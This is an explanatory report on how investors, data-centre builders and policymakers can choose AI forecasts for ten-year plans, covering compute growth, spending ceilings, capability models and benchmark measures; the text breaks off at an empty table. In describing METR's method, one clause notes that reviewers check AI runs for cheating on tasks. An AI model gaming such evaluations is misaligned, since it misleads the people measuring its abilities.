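# Choosing AI forecasting methods for ten-year plans by investors, builders and policymakers

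## What a ten-year plan needs from an AI forecast

An AI forecast is a claim about how much computing power AI developers will have, what their systems will be able to do, how many firms will use them, or how much output, jobs and profits will change as a result. A forecasting framework is a repeatable way of getting from evidence to such a claim. Some forecasters extend a trend in computing power or test scores. Others build models of the economy, poll experts, or model AI that speeds up its own development. Their forecasts differ widely, partly because they are about different things.

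Choosing a forecast therefore begins with the decision it has to serve. Three kinds of planner make commitments of about ten years based on some view of AI. Investors allocate portfolios, make loans and value companies whose profits are mostly in the future. Builders develop AI products and build data centres and their power supply. Policymakers write laws and budgets, plan electricity grids and fund worker training. These planners can undo their mistakes at very different speeds. A fund can sell a share in a day, though perhaps at a bad price, while a grid operator has to order new lines years before the load arrives. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) projects that data centres' electricity demand will quadruple by 2035, to 7% of world consumption. Grid limits in the US and Europe already delay new connections.

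### Three decisions

The example for investors is a pension fund deciding how much to invest in AI companies. *'There is no escaping'* (John, 2026) reports that the Equable Institute, a pension research nonprofit, counted $578 billion to $707 billion of AI-related companies in US state and local pension funds, or 9% to 11% of their assets. The largest single AI holding was the chipmaker Nvidia, whose shares fell 47.5% between October 6 and November 20, 2026, then recovered part of the loss. If all the holdings Equable counted had fallen that far, the funds would have lost roughly $275 billion to $335 billion. Such losses widen the gap between a plan's assets and the benefits it owes, and taxpayers or public services usually cover that gap.

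Trustees first have to find out how much of their fund is invested in AI, which is hard. Equable's figure for Nvidia is about 0.7% of all the funds' assets, while the Reason Foundation, a think tank, puts Nvidia at about 2.5% of the average fund. John gives both numbers without reconciling them; the two organizations may count index funds differently. There is also no standard definition of an AI holding. The Chinese journalist 赵 explains in *如何回避AI？* ("How to avoid AI?") that it could mean a pure chipmaker or any ordinary firm that uses the technology. One Los Angeles County fund reviewed its own portfolio and estimated its exposure at 8% to 19%. The UK's Pensions Regulator has issued guidance on the concentration risk, the subject of a trustees' briefing announced by Tapper (2026) in *Adam Gillespie of XPS on the concentration risk of AI investment*. Once trustees know their exposure, they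 need a view on whether AI companies will earn more or less than share prices already reflect, because they could be right about the technology and still lose money.

The builder's case is a firm deciding on a one-gigawatt data centre, which draws as much electricity as about a million US homes. Most of the bill is capital spending, or money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power plants. The research group Epoch AI tracks such sites through satellite images and permits. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware, and a construction time of 1 to 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of $35 billion from the broker Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia. Bernstein thought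 Nvidia was probably basing its figure on later, more expensive chips. A gigawatt of total facility power costs closer to $30 billion, because it includes power for cooling and so supports fewer servers.

How long the equipment stays profitable matters more to the decision than its purchase price. Epoch AI converts a purchase price into a yearly cost by multiplying it by a capital recovery factor, r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n), where r is the yearly cost of capital and n is the asset's life in years. The factor is 0.24 for servers and 0.13 for the building, so each dollar spent on servers costs 24 cents a year. Including power, staff and taxes, a one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year. That rises to $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. A forecast of what AI will be able to do helps this firm only if it helps predict what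 customers will pay to use four-year-old or six-year-old chips.

The policymaker's case is a finance ministry projecting its tax base. The best-documented example is the United States, where the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's nonpartisan budget forecaster, publishes its numbers in detail. Its ten-year baseline is a conditional forecast, which projects one thing on the assumption that another happens. CBO (2026) projects what the budget would look like "if laws governing taxes and spending generally remained unchanged". If Congress changes the law and the deficit then differs, the forecast has not failed. CBO also varies the economic conditions. The four less favourable scenarios in its *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* would each add between $166 billion and $379 billion to a ten-year deficit of $24.4 trillion.

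For a ministry worried about AI, the assumption to look at is how national income divides between wages and profits. CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projects that wages and salaries will stay at about 42% of gross domestic product (GDP) through 2036, while domestic corporate profits fall from 11.3% to 10.0%. If AI replaced many workers, wages' share would probably fall and profits' share would probably rise. By a rough estimate from the same tables, payroll taxes bring in nearly 14 cents per dollar of wages, before any income tax, while the corporate income tax brings in about 12 cents per dollar of profit. Shareholders also pay some tax on dividends and gains, but a shift from wages to profits would still probably cost the government money.

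The size of AI's effect on the US federal budget depends on things that no forecast of AI's abilities covers. *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026), a brief from the research organisation RAND, identifies two of them, whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether firms can charge monopoly prices for AI. The brief estimates that AI could displace 10% to 15% of American working hours over 15 years, with lawyers, analysts and software developers hit hardest. These workers pay a lot of tax on their labour, and such taxes supply about two-thirds of federal revenue. On the other hand, *AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt* (Bove, 2026) reports an estimate that faster productivity growth could cut deficits by $2.2 trillion, though longer lifespans and a shrinking labour force are among the effects that could offset the savings. AI could therefore raise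 or lower deficits, and planners can't tell which from a forecast of faster growth alone.

### From computing power to economic effect

All three decisions depend on the later steps in how AI affects the economy. Developers buy computing power and use it to make more capable systems. They sell those systems to people and firms, whose use of them then changes output, wages and profits. Most of the frameworks measure one of these steps and rely on assumptions about the others.

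The chain starts with compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run AI. Forecasters count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. They often describe its growth by a doubling time, the time it takes to double. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is a factor of 3.3 a year. The doubling time matters far more to a ten-year plan than to next year's budget, because over ten years capacity would grow by a factor of about 145,000 if it doubled every seven months, but by about 1,000 if it doubled every twelve.

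Researchers measure the next link, capability, mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare AI systems. A benchmark is useful only until it reaches saturation, when scores bunch near the top and no longer distinguish the best systems. SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, has reached that point. The best systems went from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in a single year, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). Some newer measures use the length of task a system can complete, which has no fixed ceiling.

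Adoption comes next. Surveys can show how many firms use AI, but a firm that tried a chatbot once and a firm that rebuilt its accounts department around AI may both answer yes. The last link is economic effect, which economists usually look for in productivity. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labour and capital, so it comes closer to separating the effect of technology from the effect of buying more machines.

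A forecaster who extends the compute trend assumes that more compute will keep increasing capability. Extending benchmark scores gives evidence about capability, but the forecaster still has to assume that firms will hand over the corresponding work. Growth models start at a later stage. The economist chooses how many tasks AI will take over and how much that will save, then calculates the effect on output, so the capability forecast is an input. Models of AI research describe how capability feeds back into the speed of progress, and include little about customers. Expert panels are more flexible because an organiser can ask about any link, but the experts mostly leave their assumptions about the other links unstated.

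These assumptions can fail. The United States has more than ten times as many data centres as any other country, yet Stanford HAI ranks it 24th in the share of people using generative AI, at 28.3%. Studies of customer support and software development find productivity gains of 14% to 26%, but *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a mid-2026 review by four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), found that the effect on the whole US economy still looked small. Economic results also affect investment in compute. The review attributes the data-centre boom both to existing demand and to demand that investors expect. If the economic effect disappoints, investors may stop paying for compute, and a forecast that treated compute as a fixed starting point will be wrong.

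As of December 2026, the early links are well ahead of the later ones. In April, Stanford HAI reported that several AI systems matched or beat human baselines on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics, and that generative AI had reached 53% of the population within three years. Carollo and colleagues found that most US firms still used AI lightly or not at all, and that its effects on jobs were small and mixed. Spending has run ahead of both. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at five of the largest cloud companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

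### Five tests

A planner can put the same five questions to any forecast, whichever framework produced it.

1. Does the forecast concern the quantity on which the decision turns? For the pension fund that is profit relative to price, for the data-centre firm the earnings of ageing chips, and for the ministry taxable wages and profits. A forecast of anything else needs extra assumptions to reach the decision, and the planner should write them down, because they may be shakier than the forecast.

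2. How far ahead has it been accurate? A good record at one year is weak evidence about ten. Some of the data on AI is young: the growth rate that Stanford HAI reports for the total capacity of AI hardware begins in 2022, so nobody has yet seen how well a ten-year extension of it would have done. Forecasters who check themselves are rarer than they should be. CBO (2026) lists evaluating the accuracy of its estimates, and comparing them with its previous ones, among its regular work.

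3. Does it come with a range? In CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), the agency gives a two-thirds chance that GDP, before adjusting for inflation, will grow by between 2.7% and 5.1% a year on average from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. Compounded over those twelve years, the top of the range is an economy about a third larger than the bottom. A single number would hide that. So would the cost estimates for a gigawatt, which are several single numbers from people counting different things.

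4. Would anything show early on that it is wrong? CBO's projected fall in the profit share does well here, because the agency publishes values for each of the next few years. American pre-tax corporate earnings have in fact grown by 30% in a year, according to Hindustan Times' *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world's fiscal crunch* (2026). The two measures of profit may not match exactly, and one year is one year, but a ministry relying on the projection has a reason to look again in 2026 instead of 2036.

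5. Do updates arrive faster than the plan must change? CBO published views of the economy in September 2025, January 2026 and February 2026, often enough for a yearly budget. Nvidia's shares lost almost half their value in under seven weeks, quicker than many boards of trustees meet. For the data-centre firm the dates that count are those on which it signs for land, power and chips, and an update that arrives after the last signature is of little use.

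CBO's assumption about AI meets some of a ten-year plan's needs but not others. The agency expects AI to make US output 1% higher in 2036 than it would otherwise be (Fortune, 2026), or about 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year. The assumption is part of a forecast with a published range and frequent updates, but it concerns total output, while the ministry's problem is the split between wages and profits. An error in it would also be nearly impossible to detect early, because a tenth of a point is too small to distinguish from the ordinary noise in growth figures. Even much larger movements are hard to interpret. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, examines a recent stretch of roughly 2.5% productivity growth and finds that the apparent technology boom vanishes after adjustment for the business cycle.

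CBO's allowance for AI is small, but official growth forecasts are far apart. CBO expects the economy to grow by about 1.8% a year after inflation, while the White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026) forecasts 3.0%. After ten years, the faster-growing economy would be about 12% larger. If inflation and revenue's share of GDP were the same in both cases, the faster growth would bring in roughly another trillion dollars in 2036 alone, compared with about $80 billion from CBO's allowance for AI. A ministry that chose the higher forecast because AI was advancing quickly would be relying on every step from AI progress to economic growth.

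## Projecting computing power and what limits its growth

Compute is the easiest part of AI development to count, because chip sales, power connections and cloud spending all leave records. A forecaster collects data on chip sales, training runs and spending, splits past growth into its parts and projects each part forward separately. Finally, the forecaster checks whether the available electricity, factory output and money could support the total.

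Even measuring current computing power involves guesswork. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier and 0.2 the year before that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes a mix of older and newer chips to convert the 2025 figure to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. As a check, Epoch AI combined OpenAI's reported $16 billion cloud bill with plausible hourly prices for chips and got a broadly similar answer. But if OpenAI's gigawatts include cooling, the true number of H100-equivalents could be up to 30% lower.

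### Splitting growth into its parts

The compute in a training run is the number of chips, times the speed of each chip, times the share of that speed the software uses, times the length of the run. It is also the cost of training times the compute each dollar buys. In both cases, multiplying the yearly growth factors of the parts gives the yearly growth factor of the total. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives the rates below. The last column compounds them over ten years.

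| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest language-model training runs (since 2020) | 5× | 5.2 months | 9.8 million× |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | 6.6 months | 276,000× |
| Capacity of newly sold AI chips (since 2024) | 2.5× | 9 months | 9,500× |
| Chip performance per dollar (since 2023) | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 54× |

If training costs grow 3.5× a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49×, training compute should grow 5.2× a year. That is close to the measured 5×, although the series cover different years. Industry-wide, the largest cloud companies had been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives 2.5×, which matches the growth in newly sold capacity. In both cases higher spending contributes more than better chips, so forecasting compute depends largely on forecasting spending.

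One of these rates, the growth in newly sold capacity, has already dropped sharply. It was about 6× in 2023, when developers rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. A forecast that extended that rate for another three years would now be too high by a factor of about 14.

Training runs have been growing twice as fast as the supply of new chips. This was possible because even the largest run used only about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity while it ran, according to Epoch AI's September 2025 report *AI in 2030*. If that share doubled every year, a single run would need every AI chip in the world in a little over five years. Developers have also run their chips for longer, which increases the total computation in a training run without using a larger share of the world's chips.

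Training runs probably can't get much longer. In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Yafah Edelman, the group's head of data, thought three to six months was a reasonable length. A developer that waits can start with better chips and algorithms, and it also needs time to turn a trained model into a product. Edelman estimated that without longer runs, training compute would grow 2.5× to 3× a year. That would mean longer runs had contributed a factor of 1.7 to 2 a year, well above the 30% that Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, recalled in the same conversation, so it is uncertain how much of past growth came from longer runs.

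Edelman expected the slowdown within about two years, with perhaps another year before it showed in released models. The 5× figure from November 2026 is weak evidence against this because it is an average since 2020, which would hide a recent change, and because Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025.

### Power, chips, data and money

*AI in 2030* extends the trends to 2030 and examines whether any input would run out before then. Google DeepMind commissioned it, though the views are Epoch AI's own. If the trends continue, the largest training run of 2030 would use about 10^29 FLOP, roughly 1,000 times the largest of 2025. The biggest computing cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years to do that much arithmetic. Edelman also expected a run of this size by 2030, which is hard to reconcile with the predicted slowdown, because five years of growth at 3× a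 year gives a factor of only 243. Developers would have to make up the difference by devoting whole data centres to one run.

Electricity looked like the hardest physical input to supply. The power needed for the largest training runs had been growing 2.1× a year and had passed 100 megawatts. Epoch AI projected that it would reach about 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than all but the largest power plants generate. Growth of 2.1× a year multiplies power demand by 41 over five years, so reaching 10 gigawatts requires a starting point closer to 250 megawatts than 100. Developers could get around a local shortage by spreading a run across several sites, or by building off-grid gas plants or solar farms with batteries. In the summary of *What will AI look like in 2030?*, Epoch AI judged power unlikely to be a bottleneck before 2028.

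Epoch AI expected total installed chip capacity to keep growing 2.3× a year. Most past growth in training compute had come from using more chips at once, and developers had already planned the next generation of clusters. The supply of training data was less certain. Training datasets had been growing 2.7× a year, and the largest runs could use up all public human-written text before 2030. Images, audio and video might expand the supply tenfold. AI systems can also generate training data, especially in fields such as programming where a computer can check the answers, but it is still unclear how widely that helps.

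Epoch AI called investment a key uncertainty. The hardware for one leading cluster would cost more than $100 billion by 2030. Developers' revenues were growing 2× to 3× a year, fast enough to match such sums if that growth continued. Investors might stop earlier, or spend well ahead of revenue.

A year later, the projections that can be checked look low. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, against the projected 2.3×. The report projected that training costs would grow 2× to 3× a year, and Epoch AI now estimates 3.5×. Power has not yet stopped the largest sites from growing. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, for example, has an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That growth may slow, though. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If no other site passes it first, the capacity of the largest site will have grown by about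 2.2× a year, compared with 3.3× a year so far.

Memory chips have become a tighter constraint. In April, the research firm Gartner (2026) forecast that the price of DRAM, the working memory in servers, would rise 125% during the year and that the shortage would last into 2027. By August, Gartner (2026) had raised its forecast for the chip industry's 2026 revenue from $1.3 trillion to $1.6 trillion, more than half of it from memory. There have also been construction delays. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

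A price rise increases spending figures and a delay lowers them, but both mean less compute than planned. Anyone using spending to track compute has to separate the two effects.

### How much more the leading labs can take

The leading labs' compute can grow faster than the world's as long as they can keep increasing their share of it. Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis estimates how much larger that share can get. OpenAI used roughly 10% to 15% of the AI compute operating at the end of 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used between 20% and 30%. Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's AI compute, but they used much of it for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers. Their AI labs may have had about 15% of the world total. The five developers together therefore probably had less than half.

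These shares are rough because nobody outside the industry knows how many of the about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then were running. If chips took three months to install, 16 million were in operation. A six-month delay would lower that to 12 million and make the labs' shares correspondingly larger.

OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 4× a year through 2025, while the world's grew about 3×. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's capacity and theirs keeps growing a third faster than the total, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Labs can get some of this growth by renting existing chips. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. But other customers hold long contracts for much of the remaining capacity, so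 the labs may find it expensive to get.

Once the labs have most of the world's AI compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. To keep it growing 4× a year, the whole industry would then have to multiply its capital spending by about 2.7 each year, even if chips kept improving at the current rate of 1.49× a year (4 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 2.7). Epoch AI thinks total AI capital spending might be $1 trillion in 2027, and concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. Epoch AI does not predict that progress would otherwise stop. Companies could still add chips each year on a flat budget and improve their models with the compute they have.

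For the data-centre firm, OpenAI's growth is therefore a poor guide to total demand, because part of that growth comes from OpenAI taking a larger share of a slower-growing market. Electricity demand grows more slowly still, because newer chips do more with each watt. *AI in 2030* cites projections that total AI power use will grow 1.5× to 2× a year.

### When spending has to slow down

In October 2026, the market research firm TrendForce forecast that capital spending by nine large cloud companies would rise 106% to $957 billion in 2026, then another 60% to more than $1.5 trillion in 2027 (EconoTimes, *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion*, 2026). The nine companies are Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.

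If spending kept growing 1.6× a year, it would reach about $3.9 trillion in 2029, $6.3 trillion in 2030 and just over $10 trillion in 2031. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* puts world output at $126 trillion in 2026 and $158 trillion in 2031, so the nine companies' capital spending would rise from 0.8% of world output to 6.3% in five years. If both trends continued to 2036, spending would reach $105 trillion, more than half of world output.

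Nobody knows how high the share could go, but the date at which growth must slow depends surprisingly little on the answer. The number of years left is

ln(s / s₀) / ln(g / w)

where s₀ is the share today (0.76%), s is the highest share the economy could bear, g is the yearly growth factor of spending (1.6) and w is that of world output (1.046 in the IMF's figures). A ceiling of 5% leaves 4.4 years, 10% leaves 6.1 and 20% leaves 7.7. Quadrupling the ceiling buys a little over three years. Unless AI makes the world economy grow much faster, the trend therefore has to bend by about 2034, well within a ten-year plan made today.

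Some of this spending has nothing to do with AI. TrendForce expects AI server sales to total about $479 billion worldwide in 2026. The nine companies must account for less than that, since firms such as Tesla and CoreWeave also buy AI servers. The rest of the $957 billion pays for buildings, power equipment, ordinary servers and other things, some of which are also used for AI. But if only half the total counted as AI spending, the date would move back by just 1.6 years.

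The growth rate of cloud providers' capital spending is a bigger problem. TrendForce recently raised its forecast for 2027 growth from 50% to 60%, and 金融界's *TrendForce：预计2026年全球CSP资本支出总额逾9570亿美元 明年续增60%* (2026) attributes the change to more expensive servers, higher component prices because of shortages, and suppliers asking for payment in advance. None of these adds servers. TrendForce expects AI server shipments to grow by almost 36% in 2027 and revenue from them to grow by more than 90%, so the average price would rise by roughly 40%. Some of that increase pays for more powerful machines, but some of it covers the higher cost of scarce memory.

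Short-range forecasts of spending have also been far too low. In October 2025, TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) forecast $520 billion for 2026. TrendForce's latest forecast for that year is 84% higher. The later total adds ByteDance, but this explains little of the difference, since TrendForce's *Combined CapEx of Top Eight CSPs to Exceed $710 Billion in 2026* (2026) already forecast $710 billion in February without it. The companies' own plans were a better guide. Fitzgerald's tally of planned spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft rose from at least $640 billion in January 2026 to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October, an increase of up to 16%. The October range was slightly below July's because of Microsoft's delays.

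### From compute to capability

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives a formal estimate of how long a slowdown in compute growth would delay more capable AI. It measures capability by the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled human would need.

Their model starts with two equations. The first is

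Y = F(A × C)

where Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used for training and A measures how good the algorithms are. Algorithms that are twice as good have the same effect as twice the training compute. The second describes how algorithms improve, and comes from the economics of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute researchers use for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help. A positive β means that each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last, because researchers have already found the easier ideas.

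In this model, if experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithms settle into steady growth at λ/β times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues then assume that developers divide their compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, which gives

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here, growth means the rate at which a quantity's logarithm increases, and γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025. If both rates are constant, γ must be constant too, and the growth of time horizons is proportional to the growth of compute, so halving compute growth would halve time horizon growth.

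The paper puts γ at about 0.45 and cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, time horizons grow about 0.89 times as fast as compute, so doubling research compute would eventually lengthen the tasks that AI can do by about 85%. Nearly half of that gain would come from better algorithms, found through the experiments that the extra compute allows.

If γ is constant, then in a family of models built with the same algorithms at different sizes, a graph of the logarithm of the time horizon against the logarithm of training compute should be a straight line, and different families should have the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues tested this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, mostly estimating time horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences in level between families and benchmarks. Meta had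 trained all its Llama sizes on the same text, so some sizes used their compute less efficiently than others. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%.

The fit is good, but it rests on only two families, and the line flattened somewhat at the top. Whitfill and colleagues say the test is not decisive. They also tried a curve that allows γ to fall as compute grows. It fitted slightly better, and under it a slowdown would delay one-week tasks at 50% success by seven years instead of two.

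Their main projection uses OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumes that growth then stays at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute grows at about its historical pace until 2028 and more slowly after that. AI would then reach 50% success on one-month tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the historical trend implies. It would reach 80% success on those tasks seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth has slowed.

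All of this assumes that compute alone limits research. The second equation includes no researchers, human or artificial, and Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contestable. Adding human staff changes the result only slightly: in a version where OpenAI's workforce keeps growing 1.6× a year, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

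AI systems that do research would change the forecast much more. AI already does a growing share of the research at the leading labs, and if it can do research by itself, better algorithms also mean more and better researchers. Progress could then continue at full speed, or accelerate, even as growth in compute slowed. The 2033 date would be too late, possibly by years, and the model could not show this because it assumes there is no such feedback.

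There is now some evidence against strict proportionality. The paper used a trend in which time horizons doubled every seven months. In November 2026 METR, the organisation that measures them, reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which means they were growing nearly twice as fast. Epoch AI's estimate of growth in training compute has not risen to match. The comparison is rough, because METR has since changed its tasks and there is little data on recent training runs. The simplest explanation is still that something other than compute has sped up.

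Forecasters at Epoch AI have underestimated capability as well. *AI in 2030* gave autonomously proving a substantial new theorem as an example of a task on which AI showed little improvement with scaling. Edelman, more boldly, said in the podcast that an AI solution to the Riemann hypothesis within five years would not be very surprising. Little more than a year later, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it found with the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported. Alpöge guided the approach, so the work was not fully autonomous, and Epoch AI had described its projections as a minimum. Still, a planner who inferred from the projected compute what AI would be unable to do would have been wrong within fourteen months.

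### Two, five and ten years ahead

A two-year compute forecast can support firm commitments. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so work must already be under way on most of the large sites that will open by the end of 2028. If spending on chips stayed flat, better chips would still raise the computing capacity sold per year to 2.2 times today's level in two years. If the current trend continued, it would rise to about six times today's level. Planners can use that range to order equipment or plan grid connections, though equipment prices are much harder to predict than quantities.

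Over five years, the same calculation gives 7 to 98 times today's sales, and the slowdown in spending could come at almost any time in that period. The data-centre firm can plan on a range but shouldn't borrow on the assumption that sales will reach the top of it. Performance per dollar is a more useful guide. If that keeps rising 1.49× a year, a server bought today will compete in five years with machines that do seven times as much for the same money. *AI in 2030* gives a rate of 1.3× a year, which would make the factor a little under four. Either way, the firm should expect the price of an hour on its old chips to fall a lot unless shortages persist.

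Over ten years, projected growth in computing power ranges from 54 times to about 9,500 times. Reaching the top of the range would take 177 times as much spending as today. For the nine cloud companies, that would mean spending about $169 trillion a year, more than the IMF's figure for the entire world economy in 2031. Anyone whose plan relies on the top of the range is therefore assuming an economic transformation, and should state that assumption. A finance ministry or pension fund can use the bottom of the range as a cautious estimate of how much compute will be on sale. Even this estimate assumes that spending does not fall and that chips keep improving by half every year, a rate that Epoch AI has measured only since 2023.

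## Projecting what AI can do from benchmark scores

A planner who knows how much compute developers will have still needs to know what their systems will be able to do. Benchmark scores are the most direct evidence, but a trend in scores ends once systems score close to the maximum. For example, the best score on Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared it saturated.

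Early scores would have been a poor guide to that date. Percentage scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at both ends and fast in the middle. If Tier 4 followed the simplest such curve between its two known scores, the best score after three months was 18%, and a straight line through those three months would have reached 97.6% about seven months late. Forecasters could learn nothing more from Tier 4 after September.

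Forecasters now rely mostly on two measures built to outlast any single benchmark, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### Task length in human time

The research nonprofit METR reports a length of task instead of a percentage. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

1. METR hires skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists and times them on each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person took two hours and another took eight, the task counts as four hours long.
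2. The AI system attempts each task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools as the people had. Software scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success, p, from the task's human time in minutes, t:

   ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

4. METR finds the human times at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. These are the system's 50% and 80% time horizons.

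The left side of the equation is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable system has a higher α, and β is how much the log odds fall each time the task length doubles.

Suppose a system solves 92% of tasks that take a person 16 minutes, 77% of 64-minute tasks, 50% of 256-minute tasks and 23% of 1,024-minute (about 17-hour) tasks. The curve through these points has α = 4.8 and β = 0.6. At 50% success the log odds are zero, so log₂ t = 4.8 / 0.6 = 8 and t = 2⁸ = 256 minutes, a little over four hours. At 80% success the log odds are ln 4 ≈ 1.386, so log₂ t = (4.8 − 1.386) / 0.6 = 5.69 and t is about 52 minutes.

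That fivefold gap is realistic. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* and found 80% horizons about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons. The 80% figure matters more to a business that needs reliable work, but it is the weaker estimate. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) explains that the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit the top and bottom of the data separately. Better results on very long tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon, even if the system does no worse on short ones.

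A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, and AI is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes. The system has an even chance of success across tasks of that length overall, but its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people whose times set the scale were new to each project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer. An experienced employee would often need less time.

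### One scale from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses existing benchmarks and links them through the systems that have taken more than one. The method comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who answered different questions. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index of the same type:

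p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, θ is the system's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates weaker systems from stronger ones. A computer searches for the values of θ, b and a that best fit all the known results at once.

When some systems have taken both an easy benchmark and a hard one, the scale can continue on the hard one after the easy one saturates. Suppose an old system scores 50% on the easy benchmark. A newer one scores 90% on the easy benchmark and 20% on the hard one, and the newest scores 60% on the hard one. If a is 1 for both benchmarks, the newer system is ln(9) = 2.2 units above the old one. The newest is another 1.8 units up, the difference between the log odds of 60% and 20%. It is therefore 4.0 units above the old system, although the two never took the same test.

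Epoch AI scales its scores so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. It estimates that scores have risen 14 points a year since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166. That is 16 points above GPT-5 after roughly thirteen months, close to the 14-point annual trend.

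A single ECI score hides differences between fields. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics alone, but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The units are also hard to interpret. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale of AI capability has equal steps the way the Celsius scale does. If so, a rise from 150 to 164 may not be the same improvement as a rise from 130 to 144, and a steady gain of 14 points a year doesn't prove steady progress. A score of 180 also doesn't correspond to any particular kind of work. A planner can use the ECI to see whether progress has sped up or slowed down, but needs something like the time horizon to say what that progress means for the work AI can do.

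### How fast horizons have grown

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR later published faster rates, mostly in *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 update that enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported the latest rate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks.

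| Published | Tasks | Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
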